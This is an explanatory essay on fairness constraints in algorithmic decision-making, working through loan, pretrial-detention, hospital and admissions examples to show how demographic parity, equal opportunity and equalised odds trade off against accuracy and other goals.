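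The percentages are less reliable than the reasoning because they come from a model of a lender rather than from a bank's accounts, and the break-even point comes from a customary cut-off. The outcome is default on any account, not just on a new loan. The researchers chose this broader measure because it showed the difference between their two definitions more clearly, as the chance of defaulting on a new loan was only about 2% at a score of 620. The ranking could also change in another population, except that equal opportunity is always at least as profitable for the lender as equalised odds, because every rule that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies equal opportunity.

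Later work with newer models found a similar effect from separate cut-offs. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) gave low- and moderate-income areas their own cut-off for predicted default. This significantly narrowed the gap between these areas and others in the share of non-defaulters the model correctly identified.

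Hardt and colleagues treat a breach of equalised odds as grounds for investigation, not as proof of discrimination. To show why, they constructed two imaginary populations with identical joint statistics for score, group and repayment. In one, the most accurate score draws partly on a trait that merely marks group membership, such as the language people speak at home. In the other, it draws only on something like wealth, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. An auditor with only the joint statistics could not tell whether the lender was profiling people by background or responding to their finances.

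### Why each group gets one cut-off

Suppose a lender approves someone in group A who has a 60% chance of repaying and refuses someone else in group A who has a 90% chance. Swapping the two decisions keeps the group's approval rate the same, and therefore the gap between groups, but raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.6. The lender can improve any rule that produces such a pair, so the most accurate rule produces none. Under that rule, the lender approves the people most likely to repay in each group, down to some cut-off. Wilms and Heitz prove a general version of this argument that covers a wide range of fairness measures and every level of tolerance.

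The regulator requires demographic parity, and group A has the higher approval rate. The *multiplier*, m, determines where each cut-off falls. It is the accuracy the lender would gain if the regulator loosened the constraint by one unit, which economists call the shadow price. Let N be the number of applicants and s the share of them in the group in question.

1. Approving a person who repays with probability p, instead of refusing them, changes the expected number of correct decisions by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Accuracy changes by (2p − 1) ÷ N.
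2. Group A has sN members, so approving one more of them widens the gap by 1 ÷ (sN). At a price of m per unit of gap, this costs m ÷ (sN).
3. The approval is worth making if 2p − 1 is greater than m ÷ s. The cut-off for group A is therefore **1/2 + m/(2s)**.
4. Approving someone in group B narrows the gap, so the lender gains m ÷ (sN) instead of paying it. The cut-off for group B is **1/2 − m/(2s)**.

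When the constraint does not bind, m is zero and both cut-offs are 1/2. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and a counterpart for equal opportunity, where the cut-offs are 1/(2 − m/r) for group A and 1/(2 + m/r) for group B. Here r is the share of all applicants who belong to the group in question and would repay. The same reasoning applies to a lender that maximises profit, except that it starts from its break-even point instead of 1/2.

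The share s is in the formula's denominator, so the smaller group's cut-off moves further. One approval changes a small group's rate more than a large group's, so each mistake the lender accepts in the smaller group closes more of the gap.

### The 200 applicants under each rule

The lender in the first section approved 80 of the 100 people in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B, and 77.5% of its decisions were correct. It can narrow the 30-point gap in approval rates in three ways. Changing the decision for one person moves the gap by one point.

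- Refusing someone in A's middle band, who repays with probability 0.6, costs 0.2 of a correct decision, or 0.1 points of accuracy.
- Approving someone in B's bottom band, who repays with probability 0.2, costs 0.3 points.
- Refusing someone in A's top band, who repays with probability 0.9, costs 0.4 points.

The lender uses the option that loses the least accuracy until it runs out. Under demographic parity with no tolerance, it refuses all 30 people in A's middle band, which closes the gap exactly and gives the 74.5% accuracy mentioned in the previous section. The multiplier is 0.1 and each group is half of the applicants, so the cut-offs are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Nobody in group B has a repayment probability between 0.4 and 0.5, so nobody in group B gains a loan. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while nobody gains is called *levelling down*, and it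 is a serious objection to such constraints.

*Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2024) turns this reasoning into a general method. The method starts from the most accurate rule and gives each decision a *bias score*, which is the effect on the gap of reversing that decision, divided by the lender's confidence in the decision. The lender then reverses decisions from the highest score down until it meets the limit. In the example, the scores are 10 for A's middle band, 3.3 for B's bottom band and 2.5 for A's top band. Each is one divided by the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed. The method can also work without a record of anyone's group by estimating membership from other data, but its results then depend on how good that estimate is.

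A looser limit reduces accuracy less. If the regulator requires an impact ratio of 0.8 and group B's approval rate stays at 50%, group A's can be at most 62.5%. The lender then refuses an average of 17.5 people in A's middle band, and accuracy is 75.75%.

Equal opportunity also requires the lender to refuse about 17.6 people in A's middle band, so that the same share of repayers, 78%, gets a loan in each group.

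Equalised odds requires the lender to approve the same share of repayers in both groups, and the same share of defaulters. The only fixed cut-offs that do this approve everyone or refuse everyone. The best rule instead uses a lottery within the middle band, approving about 21% of that band in A and 86% in B. Both groups now receive fewer loans than before.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy |
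|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80 | 50 | 77.5% |
| Impact ratio of 0.8 | 62.5 | 50 | 75.75% |
| Equal opportunity | 62.4 | 50 | 75.7% |
| Equalised odds | 56.4 | 45.9 | 74.7% |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 74.5% |

Equal opportunity, equalised odds and demographic parity come in the same order here as in the credit-score study. Both groups lose under equalised odds here, and Hardt and colleagues similarly found that it made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

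Whether group B gains any loans depends on how likely its borderline applicants are to repay. Suppose the 50 people in B's bottom band repay with probability 0.45 instead of 0.2. The most accurate rule still refuses them, with an accuracy of 71.25%. Approving one of them now lowers accuracy by only 0.05 points, half as much as refusing someone in A's middle band. The lender therefore meets demographic parity by approving 30 more people in B, which lowers accuracy to 69.75%. The multiplier is 0.05, the cut-offs are 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, and nobody in A loses a loan.

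Group size also matters. Suppose the repayment chances are the original ones and the proportions in each band are unchanged, but A has 900 people and B has 100. Closing one point of the gap by refusing nine people in A lowers accuracy by 0.18 points, while closing it by approving one person from B's bottom band lowers accuracy by 0.06 points. So the lender now approves 30 people from B's bottom band, of whom only six are likely to repay.

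These extra loans may not help the people who receive them. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, co-written by Hardt, models what happens to borrowers after the lending decision. Even over a single step, common fairness criteria do not in general improve a group's position, and they can harm it where an unregulated lender would not.

### When the best applicants lose out

The swap argument for a cut-off works because swapping two people in the same group leaves the group's approval rate unchanged. It fails for *predictive parity*, which requires approved people in each group to repay at the same rate, because a swap changes the repayment rate.

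In a small example, all 100 people in group B repay with probability 0.55. In group A, 90 people repay with probability 0.55 and ten with probability 0.9. An accurate lender would approve everyone, but then approved people in A would repay more often than those in B. The most accurate rule that satisfies predictive parity approves everyone except the ten applicants most likely to repay.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, study a lender who maximises its own returns under a fairness constraint. They show that, depending on the population, the best rule for one group may be to admit only people below a certain chance of success. Wilms and Heitz find such upper limits for other fairness measures too, once they count the benefit or harm of each decision to the person. Some regulators may want to require equal repayment rates among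 refused applicants as well as accepted ones, which researchers call *sufficiency*. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give an exact solution for sufficiency, which again relies on randomisation.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity may set different standards for different groups, but they never favour a worse applicant over a better one in the same group. A regulator choosing a definition should know that predictive parity does not guarantee this.

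### Setting a limit or setting a price

As the first section noted, a penalty on these 200 applicants either leaves the whole gap open or closes all of it. The lender switches when the penalty weight passes the multiplier, 0.1. The rule that gives an impact ratio of 0.8 is best only at exactly that weight, where it ties with many others. No penalty weight selects this rule alone, but a regulator can get it by writing 0.8 into the constraint.

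On a graph of the best possible accuracy against the tolerance, the line for the 200 applicants rises straight from 74.5% at a tolerance of zero to 77.5% at 30 points, then stays flat. A penalty weight selects the tolerances where the slope of the graph equals the weight. If the graph curves smoothly, each tolerance has its own slope and therefore its own weight, so setting a limit and setting a penalty are equivalent. Along a straight stretch the slope is constant, so the same weight corresponds to every tolerance. If the graph has a dent, no penalty weight selects the tolerances inside it.

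Ramirez and colleagues give a minimal example of a dent. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the x where sin x equals the limit. If a weighted penalty on sin x replaces the limit, any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x further below the limit than necessary. Even using the exact multiplier for the limit as the weight gives one of these two extremes.

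A lender can remove the dents in the trade-off curve between accuracy and the gap by choosing between two rules at random for each applicant. Its average accuracy and gap then lie on the straight line between those of the two rules. Suppose the lender in the example had to treat everyone in a band alike. The best way to meet an impact ratio of 0.8 would be to refuse everyone in A's middle band, which lowers accuracy by 3 points. With a lottery, the lender approves each person in that band with probability 5/12 and loses only 1.75 points. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also uses randomisation to guarantee that a best rule exists when there are more than two possible decisions.

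The lemma from the first section guarantees a matching weight for every limit because it covers rules that may involve chance. The guarantee does not apply to a developer who trains one neural network and uses it without randomisation.

Lotteries have a moral drawback, since two people with identical records can get different decisions. In lending this problem is often small. When scores are finely graded, few people share exactly the same estimate, and Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity then needs only a fixed cut-off for each group. Equalised odds usually still needs a lottery. Their lender uses two cut-offs per group, approves everyone above the higher one and holds a lottery for applicants who score between the two.

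Even where a matching weight exists, it changes with the data. It is 0.1 for the original 200 applicants, 0.05 if B's bottom band repays more often, and 0.06 if A is nine times the size of B. A regulator might set the weight at 0.12, just enough to close the gap for last year's applicants. If the middle band then repays with probability 0.65 this year instead of 0.6, refusing those people loses 0.15 points of accuracy per point of gap closed. That is more than the weight of 0.12, so the lender accepts the penalty and the whole 30-point gap returns. Under a constraint, the gap would have stayed closed and the higher repayment rate would have caused a larger loss of accuracy.

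### Training a model to meet the limit

Real lenders train a model on past borrowers instead of working with three bands, so they need a procedure that finds the right multiplier during training. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player chooses the decision rule and the other sets a multiplier for each constraint, which is the penalty for breaking it. The multiplier rises while the rule breaks the constraint and falls while the rule meets it with room to spare. For any given multipliers, the first player only has to train a model in which some mistakes count more than others, which is a standard problem.

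The 200 applicants show how the game settles. Let the tolerance be 10 points and start with a price of zero.

1. The lender uses its most accurate rule. The gap is 30 points, 20 over the limit, so the price goes up in proportion to 20.
2. This continues until the price passes 0.1. The lender then refuses A's whole middle band. The gap is zero, 10 under the limit, so the price comes down in proportion to 10.
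3. The price hovers around 0.1. It can only stay there if the lender spends twice as many rounds at a gap of zero as at a gap of 30.

Over many rounds, the average gap is 10 points and the average accuracy is 75.5%, the highest any rule can achieve at that tolerance. The final rule picks one of the rounds at random for each applicant.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend a version of this for neural networks, in which the multipliers change during a single training run. In one test, a model had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the penalty weights they tried hit the target, but the adjustable multiplier hit it with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. The method is less reliable on non-convex problems, where the multiplier can swing back and forth, and they had to damp these swings to reach the right answer.

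Applying the limit to neural networks is also difficult because their training relies on knowing how a small change to the model would change the result. An approval is all or nothing, so a small change usually alters no decisions. Developers therefore replace the count of approvals with a smooth substitute, which can meet the limit while the real decisions break it. This is most likely when the substitute has no upper bound, because a few extreme scores can then bring two groups' averages close together even when their approval rates are far apart.

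Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth step between 0 and 1 and impose the limit as a hard constraint. They prove that if the gap measured with this substitute is within the tolerance and the step's value for every applicant is close to 0 or 1, the real gap can exceed the tolerance only slightly. They tested this on two public datasets, one on Americans' incomes and one on law students. With a gentle S-shaped curve as the substitute, the impact ratio fell well short of the target. When they made the curve 50 times steeper, the ratio closely matched the target. Penalties did worse than constraints, and on the law-school data a heavier penalty did not always reduce the gap.

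Their results for the Adult income dataset also show how much a strict limit can reduce accuracy. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Without a fairness constraint, the model's impact ratio between men and women was only 0.3 to 0.4. With a floor of 0.8, accuracy was 81.4%. Adding a second fairness constraint reduced it to 75.7%. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so predicting that for everyone would have been about as accurate. The method reliably finds a model that meets the limits, but that model may not be useful.

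Other researchers adjust only the cut-offs of a trained model. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give the example of a company whose regulator tightens the limit a few months after launch, when retraining a large model would be too expensive. Because the gap only shrinks as the multiplier rises, the company can find the new cut-offs by repeatedly halving the range of possible multipliers. They also train the original model with later adjustment in mind, and in their experiments the results were comparable to those of models trained separately for each limit.

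Sources differ somewhat on how much accuracy this kind of adjustment loses. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best equalised-odds rule needs only each person's true chance of repaying and their group. Sakata and Fukuchi cite a 2017 analysis in which adjusting a finished model under equalised odds falls short of the best accuracy. Both can be right, since a lender has only an estimate of the true chances. Adjusting the model afterwards loses little accuracy if the estimate is good, but if the model is crude, training it with the limit in place may lead it to use different information.

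Under equalised odds, a decision can also change and then change back as the limit tightens. Chen and colleagues found that some decisions they had to reverse at a tolerance of 0.15 returned to the original outcome at 0.01. An applicant refused without the constraint could be approved under a moderate limit and refused again under a strict one.

Sharma and colleagues estimate the best accuracy that any model could reach at each level of the gap, using only each person's group and estimated chance of the outcome. On real and synthetic data, their curve showed lower error than nearly all the competing methods they tested. This estimate is more directly useful to a regulator, who could use it to judge whether a firm that blames its poor accuracy on the fairness rule has built a poor model.

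### Limits that hold in training and fail in use

All these methods enforce the limit on data the lender already has, but the regulator cares about future applicants. If group A has 60 people in its top band next year instead of 50, the same rule that gave both groups a 50% approval rate will produce a 10-point gap.

Even if the population stays the same, a flexible model can fit accidents of its training data. This can make it appear fairer than it is, and so meet a fairness limit, just as it can make it appear more accurate. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tested for this on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, with gender as the protected characteristic. They compared ordinary training with three methods that penalise unfairness. All four produced a larger fairness gap on new data than on the training data, especially when there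 was little training data. Some of the fairness methods increased this difference between training and new data, in certain cases to twice its size under ordinary training.

Their theory links the size of the problem to how strongly the model depends on its sample and to the balance between groups. The second factor is 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in each group. For 1,000 people in equal groups it is 0.004. With 950 in one group and 50 in the other it is 0.02, five times as large. A lender can therefore be least sure of its fairness towards small minorities, whom such rules often exist to protect. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that a gap measured in training is a reliable guide only if the model's dependence on its sample grows more slowly than the sample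 does and no group's share of the population shrinks towards zero.

One remedy is to enforce the limit on data the model was not trained on. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, gave the two players in the game separate datasets. One player fitted the model to the training data, and the other set the penalties for breaking the limit according to the gap in a validation set. The limits then held significantly better on new data. However, splitting the data leaves the lender with fewer records for learning who repays.

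Scarce data can also change how errors are divided between groups. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a planner who must use one model for two groups and has decided how much weight to give each group's errors. With limited data, the resulting model may raise one group's errors and lower the other's, so the planner gets a different trade-off from the one they chose, even though their total loss may barely change.

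Lenders are especially exposed to this because they see repayment only for people they have approved, so they know least about the groups they have mostly refused. Fallah and colleagues work out how to spend a fixed budget on new records. If the same characteristics predict default similarly in both groups, the lender should collect more records from the group whose errors carry more weight or whose data are more variable. If the groups differ sharply and the lender cannot learn about its applicants from other sources, it should collect similar numbers of records from each group, even when one is much larger.

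## Pretrial detention in Broward County: the case for trading fairness against other goods

A lender that makes more mistakes under a fairness rule loses money, but in pretrial detention each mistake either jails someone who would have harmed nobody or frees someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. The best-known argument against hard fairness constraints comes from this setting and grew out of a dispute over a risk score called COMPAS.

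COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 using more than 100 factors, not including race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled risky. Researchers had proposed several rules to close gaps like this. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimated how much those rules would reduce public safety.

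### What each rule cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's records on 3,377 black and white defendants, and checked whether police had arrested each one for a violent crime within two years. They used their own model, trained on everything in the data except race, because it predicted violent rearrest slightly better than COMPAS. Adding race did not improve its predictions.

Every rule in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. With this number fixed, a court cannot meet a fairness rule by jailing more or fewer people. The safest rule is also the most accurate, because jailing a violent offender in place of a harmless defendant corrects two decisions.

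With no fairness rule, the court does best by detaining every defendant above a single risk threshold. This policy detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The study compared this rule with three constraints. The first was demographic parity. The second required the court to release the same share of harmless defendants in each group, which is equal opportunity if release counts as approval. The third required equal detention rates across groups only among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions.

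| Constraint | Detainees who are low-risk | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Low-risk people detained, out of 3,377 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% | about 170 |
| Equal opportunity | 14% | 7% | about 140 |
| Parity among people with similar records | 10% | 4% | about 100 |

A "low-risk" defendant here is one whom the single cut-off would have released. Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining a low-risk defendant means releasing a higher-risk one.

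These estimates come from one county, and they assume that all violent crimes are equally bad and all detentions equally harmful. The same tension can arise elsewhere, because two groups with the same average risk can have different detention rates under one cut-off if one group has more people at the extremes.

### Who bears the cost

The argument from these figures is that a binding constraint leaves some people worse off, in this case the low-risk defendants in jail and the victims of the extra violence. If many of them belong to the group that the constraint protects, a regulator that ignores these harms may hurt the people it means to help.

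The Broward figures support only part of this. Under demographic parity the court detains 30% of each group, so it raises the cut-off for black defendants and lowers it for white ones. The low-risk detainees are therefore white, and fewer black defendants are detained. Black residents could still be harmed as victims of crime, and plausibly many would be, because people often commit violence close to home. But the data do not record who the victims were.

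*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence in a hospital example. A care programme for patients with complex needs can take about 1,000 of roughly 50,000 people. If the hospital enrols the patients most likely to have high costs, 758 turn out to be high-cost and 205 are black. If a regulator requires equal opportunity, the hospital must enrol the same share of high-cost patients from each group. The best rule that complies enrols 747 high-cost patients, and only 113 of its patients are black.

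This happens because black patients in these data are more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule already finds a larger share of high-cost patients among them than in the other group. Equalising the shares means setting a higher threshold for black patients. The bank in the first section that turned away good borrowers from the worse-off group was responding to a similar mismatch.

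A regulator could avoid this by applying the limit only when the disadvantaged group does worse. Among women aged 25 to 34 in the same data, black patients have lower costs, and equal opportunity increases their enrolment. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues reply that it is still unclear why the hospital should stop at exactly equal rates instead of enrolling somewhat more or fewer black patients. That seems right, though regulators often have to pick a number they can't show is best.

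Equalising rates sometimes harms members of both groups. The same paper considers a recommendation to screen anyone whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5%, which covers 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Testing 75% of each group would require a cut-off of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients, so some Asian patients would miss a useful test and some white patients would have an unnecessary one. Nobody else gains from the equal rates, because screening, unlike detention, benefits the person tested.

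### Rules that could be better on every count

In Broward, a court gives up some safety for a smaller racial gap. The 2023 paper makes the stronger claim that common fairness constraints typically lead to decisions that are worse on every goal. Economists call a rule *Pareto dominated* if another available rule does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

The paper's main example is a college that can admit a quarter of its applicants. Everyone on the admissions committee wants a class that is academically stronger and more diverse, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. The researchers tested five definitions of fairness in a simulation with a million applicants. For every admissions rule that satisfied any of these definitions, another rule admitted a stronger class and more students from the disadvantaged group.

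The 200 loan applicants show how this can happen. Under equalised odds, the lender approved about 56 people in group A and 46 in group B, with an accuracy of 74.7%. If the lender also approved the four remaining people in B's middle band and changed no other decision, accuracy would rise to 75.1% and nobody would lose a loan. This would violate equalised odds because B's repayers and defaulters would then be approved at higher rates than A's.

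The general proof compares the number of cut-offs with the number of conditions they must meet. By the swap argument from the previous section, a rule that is not dominated must have a single cut-off in each group, so with two groups the college chooses two numbers. The limit on places and one fairness condition are enough to fix both. Equalised odds adds a second fairness condition, which the same two numbers will satisfy only by coincidence. The theorem is that, for almost every population, a rule is dominated if it satisfies a version of equalised odds or certain definitions of fairness based on the causal effects of race.

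The theorem does not apply to demographic parity or equal opportunity, because each imposes only one condition and a rule can satisfy either without being dominated. If the lender could make only 100 loans, for example, demographic parity would give 50 to each group, and any rule that lent more to group B would be less accurate. The theorem therefore does not cover the two constraints with the largest losses in the Broward table.

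Parity among people with similar records, the fairness constraint that adds the least violent crime, does worse by this test. The best rule under it uses risk cut-offs that vary with the number of prior convictions, even within one racial group. A court could prevent more violence by using a single cut-off for each group, while detaining as many black defendants and as many white defendants as that rule does.

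The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- Everyone whose opinion counts agrees about which applicants in each group are stronger, and they disagree only about the balance between groups.
- The value of admitting someone depends on what the college knows when it decides. The case where it also depends on how the student turns out is still open, apart from a proof for one family of populations.
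- Scores are finely graded, with no large clumps of identical applicants.
- The rates must be exactly equal. The researchers say that the spirit of their critique survives if the limit is approximate, but a generous enough tolerance will always allow some rule that is not dominated.

The better alternative may also be illegal, because it will often need a different cut-off for each race. In 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

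The theorem's most important assumption is that the committee cares about academic strength and diversity but not about equal rates as such. If a regulator counts reducing the gap between groups as a goal in itself, the best rule with no gap is not dominated, because no other rule has a smaller gap. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for someone who supports equalised odds only as a way to help a disadvantaged group, but much less of one for someone who thinks unequal error rates are wrong in themselves. Someone who holds that second view should still explain why they are wrong.

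*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes a compromise. A planner first applies any fairness limit set by law, then rules out every policy that could be changed to help one group without hurting the other, and finally chooses the least unfair policy that remains. This never harms both groups for the sake of equality, but it may leave a large gap between them, because it puts fairness second, whereas a hard constraint puts it first.

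### When the record is wrong

The Broward estimates count arrests, and police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime. If they patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will arrest black offenders more often than white offenders who commit the same crimes. The data would then understate the danger from white defendants, and the 9% figure would overstate the harm to the public of detaining some of them in place of black defendants.

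Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues raised this problem themselves and answered that they had counted only violent crime, for which the racial make-up of arrests matches both victims' reports and people's accounts of their own offending. The 2023 paper adds that white offenders may be slightly more likely than black offenders to be arrested for robbery or assault.

This answer works well for the outcome but less well for the inputs. The model uses prior convictions, and police are substantially more likely to arrest minorities than white people for the same drug offences. If this had badly distorted the risk estimates, we would expect adding race to improve the model's predictions, but it did not. So the bias probably makes the true loss from the constraints in Broward somewhat smaller, but is unlikely to eliminate it.

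The reply is much stronger where records are badly biased, because a constraint can then make decisions more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved this for equal opportunity. Suppose there are two groups of 180 loan applicants. In each group, 90 people look promising, and 60 of them would repay. Of the other 90, 30 would repay. The most accurate rule approves the promising applicants in both groups.

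Now suppose that two thirds of group B's repayers are missing from the lender's records, whatever their applications looked like.

1. Among B's promising applicants, the records show 20 who repaid and 30 who defaulted. The rule that best fits the records therefore refuses everyone in group B.
2. Equal opportunity forbids this unless the lender also refuses everyone in group A, and that would cause even more mistakes.
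3. The best rule left is to approve the promising applicants in both groups, which is the right answer.

| Rule | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all of group B | 70% | 58% |
| Equal opportunity | 67% | 67% |

A lender who looked only at the records would conclude that the constraint had lowered accuracy by three points, when it had actually raised it by more than eight.

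Equal opportunity works here because two thirds of B's repayers look promising with or without the missing records. Demographic parity fails because only 50 of B's 120 applicants in the records look promising, compared with half of A's, so the right rule seems to break parity.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The groups must truly have equal base rates, and the bias must affect good borrowers regardless of what their applications looked like. Group B must also not be too large, and repayment must not be too hard to predict. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extended the result to many other populations, but still assumed that the most accurate rule was fair to begin with. The theorem is therefore useful to a regulator who already has reason to believe that the groups are alike, but it can't be used to check whether they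 are.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tried something similar on the COMPAS data. They treated the recorded outcomes as true, added bias against one group, and tested how a fairness requirement in training affected the classifiers' accuracy. When they adjusted the data so that the groups reoffended at equal rates, the fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the biased outcomes but more accurate when scored against the true ones. With the original data, in which the groups' rates differ, fairness lowered accuracy when the added bias was small and raised it only when the bias was large.

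These results fully answer the accuracy objection in cases like drug arrests, where there is good evidence that different groups offend at similar rates and police treat them differently. For violent crime in Broward, they show only that the loss of accuracy is uncertain.

Biased records can also be a reason to change what the model predicts. In the hospital example, black patients are sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs, so a hospital that selects by cost overlooks some of the people who most need help. Equal opportunity would not fix this, because it also relies on the cost records. Predicting illness directly would be better, if the hospital has the data.

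### More than two options

In the Broward study, a court can only jail or release each defendant, and the number jailed is fixed. Real courts can also send defendants reminders of their court dates, require them to report to a supervisor, or offer them social services. Reminders are cheap but mainly reduce missed hearings, so they matter less for a study that counts only violent crime. Supervision and services are more relevant, and Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues suggested both. They also noted that detaining fewer people would reduce the number of harmless people in jail from every group.

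Some evidence suggests that courts have room to do this. In a Virginia experiment, randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted supervision guidelines based on a risk score. Defendants handled by those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and the people released were on average less risky than those released elsewhere.

This makes the 9% a poor estimate of how much must be given up for fairness, because it depends on a detention rate that nobody had to choose. The conflict still remains. A court with limited supervision places has to decide who gets them, and a single cut-off will still produce a racial gap if the groups differ in risk. But wrongly requiring someone to report once a week is much less serious than wrongly jailing them, so less is lost by imposing a constraint, and the inequality it prevents is also less serious.

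The study also leaves out long-term effects, as its researchers said. One of them, the law professor Aziz Huq, later argued that regulators should judge criminal justice algorithms by their lasting effects on racial stratification (Huq 2019). That would still mean judging them by their consequences, but by many more than two years of arrests.

### Whether a cost refutes a constraint

If fairness is a side constraint in Nozick's sense, the Broward table is not enough to refute it, because a constraint that never made other outcomes worse would rule nothing out. Its defenders still have to say whether they accept a 9% rise in violent crime, and those who believe that constraints can be overridden past some threshold have to say where that threshold lies.

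With separate cut-offs, a court may release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white defendant. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues point out that American courts would probably apply their strictest test to such a rule, because it treats people differently by race. A single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard, which is also a principle of fairness. So anyone who rejects the trade-off in Broward has to explain why equal rates matter more than that standard.

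A single cut-off does not prove that the standard is equal, however. The study describes an official who detains anyone he scores at 30% or more for risk of reoffending. In his county, 20% of defendants reoffend in both the black and white groups. He uses criminal records to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. He therefore detains only black defendants, though his scores are correct on average for both groups. A regulator who relies on equal standards has to inspect how the scores were made, which is harder than comparing detention rates.

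The appeal to side constraints is strongest where the constraint protects one group and burdens others. It is much weaker in the hospital example, where 92 black patients lose their places because of a rule meant to ensure they are treated equally. If the rule exists because those patients have a claim to fair treatment, it is hard to see what they gain from it.

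## A population where approving everyone is the best fair rule: the constant-predictor objection

The hospital in the previous section followed a fairness rule and ended up treating fewer black patients. A lender can go further and satisfy such a rule by refusing all 200 applicants from the first section, which leaves every gap at zero.

A lender that rejects every applicant without reading the files gets a perfect result on the regulator's measure, even though it turns down applicants in the top band, who would repay nine times out of ten. A lender that reads every file and approves 80% of group A and 78% of group B does slightly worse. A critic can reasonably say that such a test does not measure fairness, because fair treatment must include some attention to the person applying. The critic can add that the requirement is useless in practice, since a firm can comply by doing nothing of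 value.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) trace the problem to the definitions of fairness, most of which they call "underspecified". Any approval rate from 0% to 100% satisfies demographic parity, as long as it is the same for every group.

### Which requirements a constant passes

A constant predictor passes demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds because all three compare how often people in each group get a yes. Other requirements compare how well the decisions or scores match what people later do, and a constant fails these when base rates differ. The table gives the figures for the 200 applicants, where the base rate is 67% in group A and 46% in group B.

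| Requirement | What must be equal | Approve everyone | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among repayers | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Equalised odds | That rate, and the rate among defaulters | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Predictive parity | Repayment rate among approved people | 67% and 46% | Undefined |
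| Equal accuracy | Share of correct decisions | 67% and 46% | 33% and 54% |

*Calibration within groups* applies to scores. If a lender scores people as having a 56.5% chance of repaying, then 56.5% of them should repay in each group. A lender that gives all 200 applicants this score does not meet this condition, because 67% of group A and 46% of group B repay.

Requiring calibration within groups or equal accuracy instead does not answer the objection. A score of 67% for everyone in group A and 46% for everyone in group B is perfectly calibrated within groups, yet it ignores everything about a person except their group. Equal accuracy would require the lender to make three more mistakes in group A, for instance by approving five people from the bottom band, because the most accurate rule classifies 79 people correctly in group A and 76 in group B, and no rule can do better in group B.

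Accuracy on its own has the same weakness. Mittelstadt and his co-authors give the example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people. A program that tells every patient they are healthy is over 99% accurate but finds no cancers. Doctors who know this still consider accuracy, but they also ask what share of the cancers a test finds.

### What the lender's own aim adds

The main reply to the critic is similarly that the regulator supplies only the limit, and the lender supplies the aim. Speed limits work the same way. A parked car obeys all of them, but drivers still have their own reasons to travel.

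The fairness constraint always permits approving everyone and rejecting everyone, so the most accurate permitted rule is at least as accurate as the better of those two, and it is usually much more accurate. Under demographic parity with no tolerance, the lender's most accurate permitted rule gets 74.5% of the 200 decisions right, compared with 56.5% for approving everyone.

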